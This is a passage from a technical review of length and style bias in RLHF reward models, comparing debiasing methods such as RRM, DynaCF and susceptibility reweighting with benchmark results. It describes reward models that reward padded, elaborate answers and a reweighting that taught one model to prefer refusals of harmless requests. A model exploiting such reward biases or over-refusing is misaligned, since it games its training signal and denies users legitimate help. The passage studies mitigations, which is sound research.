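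The closest available comparison is the same small model trained normally on the original SHP data, which averaged 52.0%. Training on the skewed data gave 50.6%, a drop of 1.4 points, which is less than twice its standard error. The changes within categories were larger, with accuracy 6.9 points lower on Chat and 6.4 lower on Safety, but 9.2 higher on Reasoning. These differences cannot be attributed to length alone, because the skewed dataset is also smaller and Mao and colleagues do not report how often the longer reply is chosen in SHP.

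Prioritised training on the skewed data also beat ordinary training on the original data, by 3.8 points. If it had only undone the added skew, the two should have scored about the same. It may also have counteracted an imbalance already present in SHP, or other preferences that don't depend on the prompt, such as one for certain formatting. The results with larger models fit this explanation, because prioritised training gained 9 points on SHP without any added skew.

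A simpler explanation is that the remedy works by concentrating on pairs the model still gets wrong. If the original prompt has most of the weight, the prompt-free gap is nearly the same as the total gap, so selecting pairs by either gives nearly the same batches. Mao and colleagues mention training on pairs with a small total gap as an existing idea but do not test it as a baseline. Selecting difficult pairs also risks favoring mislabeled ones, which can look difficult, and Reddit votes are a noisy guide to quality.

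The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the damage. A skew of 80% makes the length rule far more useful than it is on the public datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. A one-billion-parameter model may also rely more on easy features than a larger one would, and Mao and colleagues did not train the larger models on the skewed data. Prioritising pairs by total gap would show how much of the 5.2-point gain depends on separating out the prompt-free part. Training the small model with prioritisation on the original SHP data would show how much depends on the added skew.

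## Changing the training on current preference data

Few developers still train reward models mainly on Reddit votes, so a remedy that works on that data may be less effective on newer data. Recent experiments on surface biases often use the Skywork preference set, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe in *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

### The Skywork pairs

The original release has about 82,000 pairs, and language models wrote nearly all of the answers. Another reward model, ArmoRM, determined the chosen answer in 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 in 10% and people in 17%. Any length bias in ArmoRM could therefore carry over to models trained on the data. About 8,500 pairs work against such biases, because their rejected answers look polished but contain errors. Version 0.2, which most later work uses, has about 77,000 pairs and leaves out many prompts that overlapped with RewardBench.

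Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They also tried seven other losses, but none gave a higher average score on RewardBench.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report the average lengths in version 0.2 but not how often the chosen answer is longer. The prompt and chosen answer average 623 tokens, and the prompt and rejected answer 707, so the chosen answer is 84 tokens shorter on average. Yet when an ordinary reward model was trained on these pairs, its rewards had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself tends to produce models that favor longer answers.

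That conclusion goes too far, because a mean can hide an imbalance in most of the data. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in a subset making up about 30% of the data, every rejected answer contains a stray marker of the kind that opens a chat turn, and no chosen answer does. A reward model can rank all of these pairs by the marker alone, and once it does, they have little influence on how it treats length. If the rejected answers in this subset were 500 tokens longer than the chosen ones (an invented figure), the chosen answers in the rest of the data would have to be about 94 tokens longer to produce the reported average. The model would then learn to favor longer answers from the other 70%.

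### Separating style from correctness

A benchmark can expose a preference for style by making style and correctness conflict. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In chat, the incorrect answer contains an inserted factual error. In mathematics and code, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the incorrect one is a failed attempt.

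Each answer comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits. The table compares a rule that always picks the more elaborate answer with the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

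| Split | More elaborate answer | Style rule | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | 100% | 89.0% |
| Normal | Neither | 50% | 74.7% |
| Hard | The incorrect one | 0% | 46.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, but the Skywork model's accuracy falls by 42 points from Easy to Hard. If the correct answer's lead in reward at equal style is normally distributed, the three scores imply that a more elaborate style raises an answer's reward by 0.56 to 0.75 standard deviations of that lead. This is about as much as the average lead for being correct, which is 0.67 standard deviations.

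High accuracy on Hard is not enough to show that a model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it favored plainer answers. The average over the splits is a useful second check. If the Skywork model lost its preference for style and judged content no better than before, it would score about 75% on every split, above its actual average of 70.1%.

The Hard split also mixes length with formatting, so higher accuracy on it does not necessarily mean less length bias. Hard accuracy does seem relevant to policies, though. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models and found that those with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose scores fell less when a benchmark corrected for style.

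More and better data can narrow the gap between the splits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard for a model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored 90.3% on Easy and only 54.8% on Hard. Developers who cannot collect millions of pairs can instead change how a model learns from the ones they have.

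### One weight for each training pair

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each Skywork pair affects accuracy on RM-Bench and used the estimates to reweight the data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model from Gemma 2 9B with the ordinary loss.
2. Sample 400 slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on every RM-Bench split.
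3. Use these records to estimate how the loss on each split would change if a given pair had more weight.
4. Choose the desired changes, calculate one weight per pair that should produce them, and retrain.

The estimate in the third step is called a susceptibility. With $\phi_i$ as the loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ as the loss on training pair $j$ and $L$ as the average training loss, it is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big].$$

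If the versions that do relatively well on pair $j$ also tend to do well on the Hard split, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The weights are then

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j.$$

The vector $d\mu$ contains the desired changes, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest weight changes that would produce them if the response were linear. The main target was +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. It raises the Easy loss because a preference for elaborate answers makes that loss artificially low.

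About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They acknowledge that the linear calculation is unreliable for changes this large. They chose the target and strength by trying several combinations.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
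|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, one target per split | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| The same, with refusal pairs restored | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, separate targets by domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With one target per split, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 to 17 points, but the gain on Hard and the loss on Easy cancelled out. In chat, the model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, so its preference for elaborate answers had disappeared. In code, the scores barely moved from 73% on Easy and 29% on Hard.

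The worst side effect was a fall in Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal and the chosen one is at least twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had fallen to 0.27, and more than a quarter of them had swapped labels, which taught the model to prefer refusals. Resetting their weights to 1 raised the accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard. Using separate targets for each domain avoided nearly all of the damage but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

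A simpler weighting based on length might have worked as well. Wang and colleagues' weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with how many more words the chosen answer had than the rejected one, so they were not just a penalty on length. But they tried only one length-based weighting, and it was far too strong. It raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but reduced Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. They tuned the strength of their own method but not of this one, and they concede that a gentler version might do better.

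Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each target requires another full training run. But other models can reuse the weights. The weights calculated for the 9B model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. A correction applied to a finished reward model requires neither the susceptibility estimates nor another training run, and Wang and colleagues cite gains of 10 to 13 points on Hard for the best published correction of this kind.

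### Testing on the benchmark that set the weights

RM-Bench was used both to set the weights and to measure the improvement, which weakens the claim that the gain generalises. Training the model on the benchmark would have been a more serious problem. Although there are 74,508 weights, each depends only on how its pair affects three average losses, so the weights can encode little about the answers to 1,327 prompts. They can still fit the particular styles in this benchmark, which come mostly from GPT-4o's concise, detailed and formatted answers.

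Calculating the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half would reveal any memorization. Testing whether the model resists other kinds of elaborate writing would require a different style benchmark. The gains from reusing the weights in other models don't settle either question, because Wang and colleagues measured those gains on the same prompts.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell with both targets. This benchmark is the most independent check in the study, although Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets and the strength. The results therefore show that reweighting can reduce a preference that a benchmark measures, but not that it produces a better reward model overall. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

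### Editing the chosen answer

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that change an answer's surface but keep its meaning, instead of a benchmark. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen answer with less formatting, less verbosity, a different tone or fewer stock phrases. A check discards edits that differ too much from the original or, in mathematics and code, change elements such as numbers.

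During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions against the unchanged rejected answer. If $\Delta$ is the original reward gap and $\Delta'_k$ the gap after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity and its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss are

$$s = \operatorname{mean}_k\,|\Delta - \Delta'_k| \;+\; \mu\cdot\operatorname{share}_k\big(\Delta'_k < 0\big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

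If removing headings and filler reduces the gap from 1.5 to 1.1, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. If it reduces the gap to 0.5, the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1. Pairs with padded winners therefore get less weight, which has much the same effect as reducing the share of longer winners. A pair whose winner is longer because it contains more content keeps most of its weight, since the edits don't remove content.

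The second part of the formula is meant to identify pairs in which an edit reverses the preference, but it also counts pairs that the model ranked wrongly before the edit. In a model with a length bias, the preferred response is the shorter one in many of these pairs, and training on those would correct the bias.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons made by people, rather than on the Skywork data. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with ordinary training and with DynaCF.

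| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 69.0 → 73.1 | 63.5 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 72.2 → 74.2 | 67.9 → 68.0 |

On RM-Bench, which was not used to set the weights, Hard accuracy rose with almost no loss on Easy. This is better evidence of generalisation than a larger gain on a benchmark that was also used to determine the training. But the preference for style remained strong, with gaps of 41 and 36 points between Easy and Hard. Part of the improvement came from judging content better, since Normal scores also rose. The main results do not include variation between training runs, so the smaller gains, especially on RewardBench 2, could be due to chance.

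Hard accuracy depended heavily on when the sensitivities were calculated. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them once, before training, accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results. An untrained reward model has not learned which surface features predict the winner, so its scores poorly predict which pairs will cause trouble. The susceptibility weights also stay fixed during retraining, but they come from a model that has already acquired the bias.

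### Removing length from the representation

Li and colleagues change the loss and leave the pairs as they are. Let $v$ be the model's verdict on which answer is better, and let $b$ record whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. Their objective, written with mutual information, is

$$\max\; I(v;\, x, y^+, y^-) \;-\; \lambda\, I(v;\, b).$$

The verdict should depend as much as possible on the prompt and the answers and as little as possible on which answer is longer. Neither quantity is practical to calculate exactly. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, they train a small classifier to guess $b$ from the difference between the two answers' representations, $h = h^+ - h^-$. With $q$ as the classifier's probability and $B$ as the number of pairs in a batch, the penalty is

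$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big].$$

This penalty compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own length label with how well it predicts labels from the batch as a whole. The difference is zero when the representation contains no information about length. The classifier and the reward model train in turns, so the classifier keeps learning to detect length information while the reward model learns to remove it. Unlike Bu and colleagues' penalty on the linear correlation between reward and length, this penalty can detect nonlinear relationships. On eight GPUs, it increased training time from 50 to 67 minutes.

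For a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on Skywork version 0.2, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468. That was the lowest value among the methods tested, which included Bu and colleagues' penalty and Shen and colleagues' two-model approach. The reduction is still modest, since the share of the variation in reward that length accounts for fell only from 28% to 22%. The calculation apparently pools answers to all prompts, so some of the remaining correlation may arise because safety answers are short and programs are long.

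Accuracy on each split depended heavily on the penalty's strength. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy was 88.9% on Easy and 47.9% on Hard, so the preference for style was still large. With $\lambda = 10$, the scores were 74.9% and 64.4%, and the overall RM-Bench score rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%. However, the stronger penalty caused a significant drop on RewardBench, so Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ to train their policies.

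Even this setting appears to have helped. After PPO training with their reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a raw win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval and a length-controlled win rate of 19.7%. With the public Skywork reward model, the figures were 29.4% and 13.2%. On another set of prompts, the average answer shrank from 754 tokens to 679, and a judge preferred the new policy to the original model 54.3% of the time.

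Average accuracy on nine other tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, but about three quarters of that increase came from one trivia test, TriviaQA. The Skywork reward model also produced a large improvement on that test, so the average is weaker evidence for the length penalty than the AlpacaEval results are.

### What a developer must know in advance

Suppose a reward model has learned to favor answers that begin by agreeing with the user. To apply the information-theoretic penalty, a developer must name this bias and record which answer in each pair shows it. Li and colleagues did this in an experiment where they inserted "Yes, you are right." into some training answers and added a second classifier for the phrase. DynaCF needs a rule that removes the agreement without changing the rest of the answer. The susceptibility method needs no description of the feature, but it does need a benchmark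 in which agreeable answers are often wrong. Prioritising pairs by their prompt-free gap needs the least preparation, since it assumes only that the preference doesn't depend on the prompt.

The stray marker in the Skywork data is harder to handle because nobody planned for it. The penalty would not correct for it unless a developer had already noticed it, and DynaCF would not remove it because DynaCF edits only chosen answers, while the marker appears only in rejected ones. Wang and colleagues found that their domain-specific target systematically reduced the weight of the subset containing the marker. They attribute this to the subset helping the benchmark's Easy split more than the others. That would make sense if the model had learned little about judging content from these pairs, but they did not test whether the marker was the reason.

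## Training pairs that cannot be ranked without the prompt

A reward model trained on ordinary preference data can ignore the prompt because each pair of answers appears under only one prompt. A developer can change this by also showing answers under prompts they were not written for. Singhal and colleagues' random pairing (2023) was a simple form of this. *RRM* ("robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a full method, with rules for labelling the new pairs and an argument for why training needs them.

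### Whether length causes the preference

The argument uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The label may depend on a contextual signal $S$ and an artifact $A$. $S$ measures how much better the first answer responds to the prompt than the second does. $A$ covers whatever depends on the answers alone, such as a difference in length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. An arrow from $A$ to the label means that annotators respond to length itself, whereas without that arrow longer answers win only because they tend to be better. A reward model should behave as if the arrow were absent.

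Liu and colleagues prove that the data cannot always settle which graph is right. Suppose the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(\beta_S S + \beta_A A)$, and the artifact is perfectly correlated with the signal. For example, every extra point of quality comes with exactly 50 extra words, so that $A = S/2$ with length in hundreds of words. Three different explanations then fit the labels equally well:

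| What drives the labels | Inside the sigmoid | On the training pairs | Chance that an answer wins if it is 100 words longer but no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | $2S$ | $2S$ | 50% |
| Quality and length | $1.5S + A$ | $2S$ | 73% |
| Length alone | $4A$ | $2S$ | 98% |

More data of the same kind cannot separate them, because they give the same probability for every pair.

A correlation of exactly 1 between quality and length is an extreme case. When the correlation is weaker, the better answer is sometimes shorter, and a reward model that measured quality exactly could learn from enough such pairs that quality, rather than length, determines the preference. Reward models measure quality imprecisely, however, and the earlier calculation with noisy measurements showed that this alone is enough to shift weight from quality to length.

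A perfect correlation also requires that the same two answers never appear under prompts where different answers are preferred. The answers alone determine $A$, but $S$ changes with the prompt.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Take the prompts "How do I boil an egg?" and "Why is the sky blue?" The egg prompt has a chosen answer of 90 words and a rejected one of 40. The sky prompt has a chosen answer of 200 words and a rejected one of 120. Under the egg prompt, the four answers produce these labels:

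| Comparison under the egg prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| 90-word egg answer against 40-word egg answer | The 90-word answer wins, as in the original data |
| Either egg answer against either sky answer | The egg answer wins |
| 200-word sky answer against 120-word sky answer | Tie |

Under the sky prompt, either sky answer beats either egg answer, and the two egg answers tie. The 40-word egg answer therefore beats the 200-word sky answer under the egg prompt and loses to it under the sky prompt. Even the rejected egg answer beats both sky answers under the egg prompt, because Liu and colleagues assume it is still an acceptable reply.

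The full method combines each prompt's two answers with the four answers to two other random prompts. These six answers make 15 pairs, of which 14 are new. Eight of the new pairs contain one answer written for the prompt and one taken from another prompt, and the answer written for the prompt is labeled the better one. The other six contain two answers taken from other prompts and are labeled ties.

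Each prompt's answers also serve as the losing answers for two other prompts. Every answer therefore wins four of the new comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Since the winners and losers are the same answers, they have the same average length, and the same is true of any other property of the answers alone. If a reward model scores answers without the prompt, its average reward gap on these pairs is zero. As with the two questions about Paris, its average loss therefore cannot fall below 0.693, which is also the lower limit for ties.

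### What the original pairs still teach

Liu and colleagues claim that training on the original and new pairs together removes the arrow from the artifact to the label. They argue that such an arrow would contradict the independence built into the new pairs. But the training data still includes the original pairs, where nothing makes length independent of the label.

They started from RLHFlow's collection of about 700,000 pairs, in which the chosen answer was longer around 60% of the time. Because most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, they scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with a tie counting as 0.5. The final dataset had 2.4 million examples, about 29% of them original pairs. If the additions were balanced in length, the longer answer would still win 53% of the time,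 counting a tie as half a win, and the best fixed advantage for the longer answer would fall from 0.41 to 0.12.

The filter probably corrected the rest. An ordinary reward model with a length bias makes more mistakes when the correct answer is shorter, so the filter keeps more of those pairs. In the final data, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

Even if the added pairs were perfectly balanced, a reward model could fit them and keep its length bias. Suppose it gives every off-topic answer a score of 0 and every on-topic answer a score of 10 plus a bonus for length. It ranks the on-topic answer first in every mixed pair and scores two off-topic answers equally, so it fits all the new pairs. Only the original pairs determine the length bonus, and on those pairs the bonus still lowers the loss. This reward depends on the prompt, so it would count as part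 of the contextual signal in the causal graph, even though users would still get padded answers.

Closing the loophole requires on-topic pairs in which length does not predict quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) keep the ties between off-topic answers but add pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one attribute of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. They report gains of up to 5.4 points in average RewardBench accuracy over their baselines.

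Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, object that methods like RRM never vary length while holding the content fixed. They train on some pairs that do this and on others that vary the content at a fixed length. Retraining removed their three-billion-parameter reward model's preference for length. When people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, the model agreed 49% of the time, up from 25%. But its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section fell from 72% to 49%, and its average over the benchmark's four sections was 51%, barely better than guessing.

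### Results for a ranker and for a scorer

RRM's reward model is a pairwise ranker rather than a Bradley-Terry scorer. It reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. The ordinary ranker that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison selected much longer answers than RRM did. Fitting a flexible model to skewed comparisons is therefore enough to produce length bias, even when the model doesn't score each answer separately.

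A ranker's preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. PPO in its usual form needs a score for each individual answer, which a ranker doesn't provide. The calculated minimum loss of 0.693 doesn't strictly apply to a ranker, because one that ignores the prompt could still memorize the winner of each pair.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained RRM as a Bradley-Terry scorer on 70,000 pairs from the same collection. They penalized the squared reward gap on ties, though splitting the ordinary loss equally between the two possible winners would also have worked. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, without and with the new pairs. All four reward models started from Gemma 2.

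| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker, 9B | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 |
| Ranker, 2B | 96.5 → 97.2 | 42.5 → 49.0 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 71.0 → 72.3 |
| Scorer, 9B | 96.4 → 97.2 | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 | 83.1 → 84.4 |
| Scorer, 2B | 97.8 → 96.4 | 54.8 → 57.2 | 83.2 → 68.9 | 66.2 → 79.5 | 75.5 → 75.5 |

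Chat Hard is the only section that improved every time, as expected, since RRM trains directly on recognising answers written for another prompt. The larger ranker gained 14 points, far more than any model gained from prioritised training. This gain is weaker evidence about length bias, because a model can learn to reject answers to the wrong question and still prefer the longer of two relevant ones.

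The ties train the model to rate a correct and an incorrect program equally whenever the prompt is about something else, which may explain why Reasoning fell for the rankers. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for their smaller model. But Reasoning rose by 9 and 13 points for the scorers, so the new pairs do not always harm it.

For the scorers, the Safety score fell instead. Liu and colleagues had warned of this risk, because their rules can rank an unsafe answer above a harmless off-topic one, or tie a safe answer with an unsafe one. They propose filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model. The two teams used different kinds of model and different amounts of data, so it is unclear why their scores fell in different sections.

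### Shorter answers from the policy

The effect on length is much clearer in the answers the rankers selected. Liu and colleagues sampled answers to the AlpacaEval prompts from Gemma-2-9b-it. They also trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by each 9B ranker.

| Method | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 3,072 → 1,770 | 36.9% → 47.7% | 50.1% → 53.2% |
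| Best of 64 | 2,992 → 1,770 | 40.5% → 62.8% | 57.6% → 63.0% |
| DPO | 2,416 → 1,723 | 33.5% → 52.5% | 41.1% → 43.3% |

The best-of-64 answers became 41% shorter, yet their raw win rate rose by more than 5 points. A judge that favors longer answers would have lowered that rate, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artifact of the judging. The average length of Gemma's ordinary answers, which is missing, would show whether RRM had become neutral about length or had started to prefer short answers.

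The ties between off-topic answers contributed little. Without them, DPO produced answers of 1,722 characters with a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher, at 8.44 instead of 8.31. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from comparing relevant answers with irrelevant ones. A developer could leave out the ties to avoid teaching the model that good and bad off-topic answers are equal, although Liu and colleagues did not report RewardBench scores for that version.

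### A planted phrase

Length is hard to test cleanly because it is partly a sign of quality. Liu and colleagues therefore added a feature unrelated to quality, putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers, and retrained both rankers. In the original pairs, an answer with the phrase always beats one without it, so the loss keeps falling as the bonus for the phrase grows. In the new pairs, answers with the phrase lose as often as they win, at least before filtering.

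They then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma and added the phrase to each with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. A ranker that ignored the phrase would select answers containing it at about those rates. The ordinary ranker selected them more often than RRM did at all four probabilities. The result was similar when they planted bold type and an emoji instead and tested with the emoji.

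These tests support RRM's main advantage over length penalties, which is that nobody has to specify the feature in advance. They are also easier than correcting length bias, because the phrase was planted at random and a reward model can ignore it without losing accuracy. Ignoring length can make the model slightly less accurate when longer answers tend to contain more information.

### One answer under two length requests

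RRM changes the prompt so that relevance decides which response wins. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses prompts that state what length the user wants.

They began with a prompt swap on six reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on OpenAssistant, a collection of answers ranked by people. After they replaced the prompt with a random one, the same answer won in 85% to 90% of the pairs. Unlike the test on QRM-Llama3-8B, this one examined models trained with the plain loss. Length explained much of the insensitivity. The reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right in 88% of pairs whose chosen answer was at least 100 words longer, but in only 18% of those whose chosen answer was at least 100 words shorter. (That last group may have as few as 11 pairs.)

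Adding length requests to the prompts and relabelling the pairs taught the models to follow the requests, but on average did not improve their judgement of quality. Mao and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels gave a similar result. Cai and colleagues therefore created new pairs that compare two prompts for one answer, instead of two answers to one prompt.

Suppose the chosen answer has 150 words and the rejected one has 80. The method adds two comparisons:

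- The 150-word answer should score higher under the original prompt $x$ than under $x_1$, which adds a limit of 100 words that the answer breaks.
- The 80-word answer should score higher under $x_2$, which adds a limit of 120 words that the answer meets, than under $x$.

Other requests set a minimum length. The additional loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x_1,y^+)\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y^-) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

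Training also uses the original pairs with the ordinary loss, which roughly doubles the number of comparisons. Cai and colleagues note in their conference slides that creating the new pairs doesn't require an outside language model.

Because the answer is fixed, the answer-only term $c(y)$ cancels, so no bonus for length can lower the new loss. The prompt-only term $b(x)$ remains, which creates another shortcut. If training used only the first kind of comparison, the model could lower the score of any prompt that contains a length request, without checking whether the answer meets it. The second kind rewards raising the score of those prompts instead. Cai and colleagues confirmed that both kinds are necessary. With either one alone, accuracy on length requests was between 33% and 46%, worse than guessing, and accuracy on quality stayed near or below that of ordinary training.

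A length bonus cancels out of the new loss, so the new comparisons do not penalize it, and the original pairs still reward it. RRM's pairs, by contrast, penalize it directly. Cai and colleagues argue that a model that learns to recognize length explicitly will stop using it implicitly, but the loss does not guarantee this, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

To measure quality separately from length, the test uses two versions of each pair, rewritten by GPT-4o so that the chosen answer is shorter in one and longer in the other. The length rule therefore scores 50%. Volunteers who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed with the test's labels 90.5% of the time.

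| Starting model | Quality, ordinary training | Quality, with the new comparisons | Length requests, ordinary training | Length requests, with the new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 71.5% | 51.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 72.4% | 49.0% | 93.3% |

These are large gains, and the reward models also learned to account for a user's request for a short answer, which RRM does not specifically train for. When Cai and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and kept the same test, quality rose by only 3 points for the two Qwen models and 6 for Llama.

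The policies wrote much more concisely. With the 7B reward model, PPO's answers averaged 277 words instead of 597, and the share that beat the starting model's answers rose from 40% to 49%. Part of that increase may reflect the shorter answers, because the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion.

### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues leave the preference pairs unchanged and add a measure of how well each answer reflects its prompt. If an answer addresses the question, it should be possible to work out the question from the answer, but padding and flattery make this harder.

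Their decoder is a linear map. Its input is a sparse description of the answer, made up of the 192 most active features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in Llama-3-8B's representation of the text. Its output is a prediction of Llama's internal representation of the prompt. With $u$ as the answer's features and $e$ as the prompt's representation, the reconstruction error is

$$s(x,y) = \lVert Lu + b - e\rVert^2.$$

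Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. The four answers share a subject but differ in style, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. In a test on 300 answers, the decoder's error was lower for the original than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. Comparing errors distinguished chosen from rejected answers only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The error is therefore useful for detecting added padding but almost useless for predicting which of two real answers people prefer.

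The error enters the Bradley-Terry loss as a handicap:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta + k\,[\,s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\,]\big).$$

When the two answers have equal rewards and equal errors, the pair's training weight is 0.5. The weight rises to 0.73 if the chosen answer's error is lower by an amount worth one reward point, and falls to 0.27 if it is higher by the same amount. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen answer also reflects the prompt better.

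The handicap may be far larger than one point. For the 9B model, $k$ was 64,000. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an answer about tacos has an error of 0.7713 and its padded rewrite has an error of 0.7767, a difference equivalent to about 350 reward points. If the training pairs have differences of that size, the method works almost like a filter, giving full weight to pairs in which the chosen answer has the lower error and ignoring most of the others.

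This also casts doubt on the theory behind the method. Lu and colleagues prove that the optimal reward under the new loss equals the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. With a penalty that large, the error would dominate the reward and accuracy would fall towards 50%. Accuracy rose instead, so the trained model was probably far from that optimum.

On the 70,000 pairs, the 9B model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the RRM scorer. Every test pair counts equally in these figures, so Reasoning has nearly half the weight. The 2B model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its RewardBench score but took RRM's settings from the original paper, so the small lead at 9B is weak evidence that their method is better.

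A more direct test of length bias lengthens an answer without changing its content, then shortens the result again. The ordinary 9B model scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time, while the new model did so 48.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. When the longer version drifted off topic, the new model scored the on-topic version higher in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

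The method had only a slight effect on the answers selected in best-of-8 sampling. Their average length fell from 1,667 to 1,611 characters, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the raw win rate did not change. Refusals are a particular problem for this method because the request is often harder to infer from a good refusal than from a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues switch the handicap off when the chosen answer's error is much higher than the rejected one's, but Safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points for the 9B model and 4.2 points for the 2B model.

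## When a longer answer really is better

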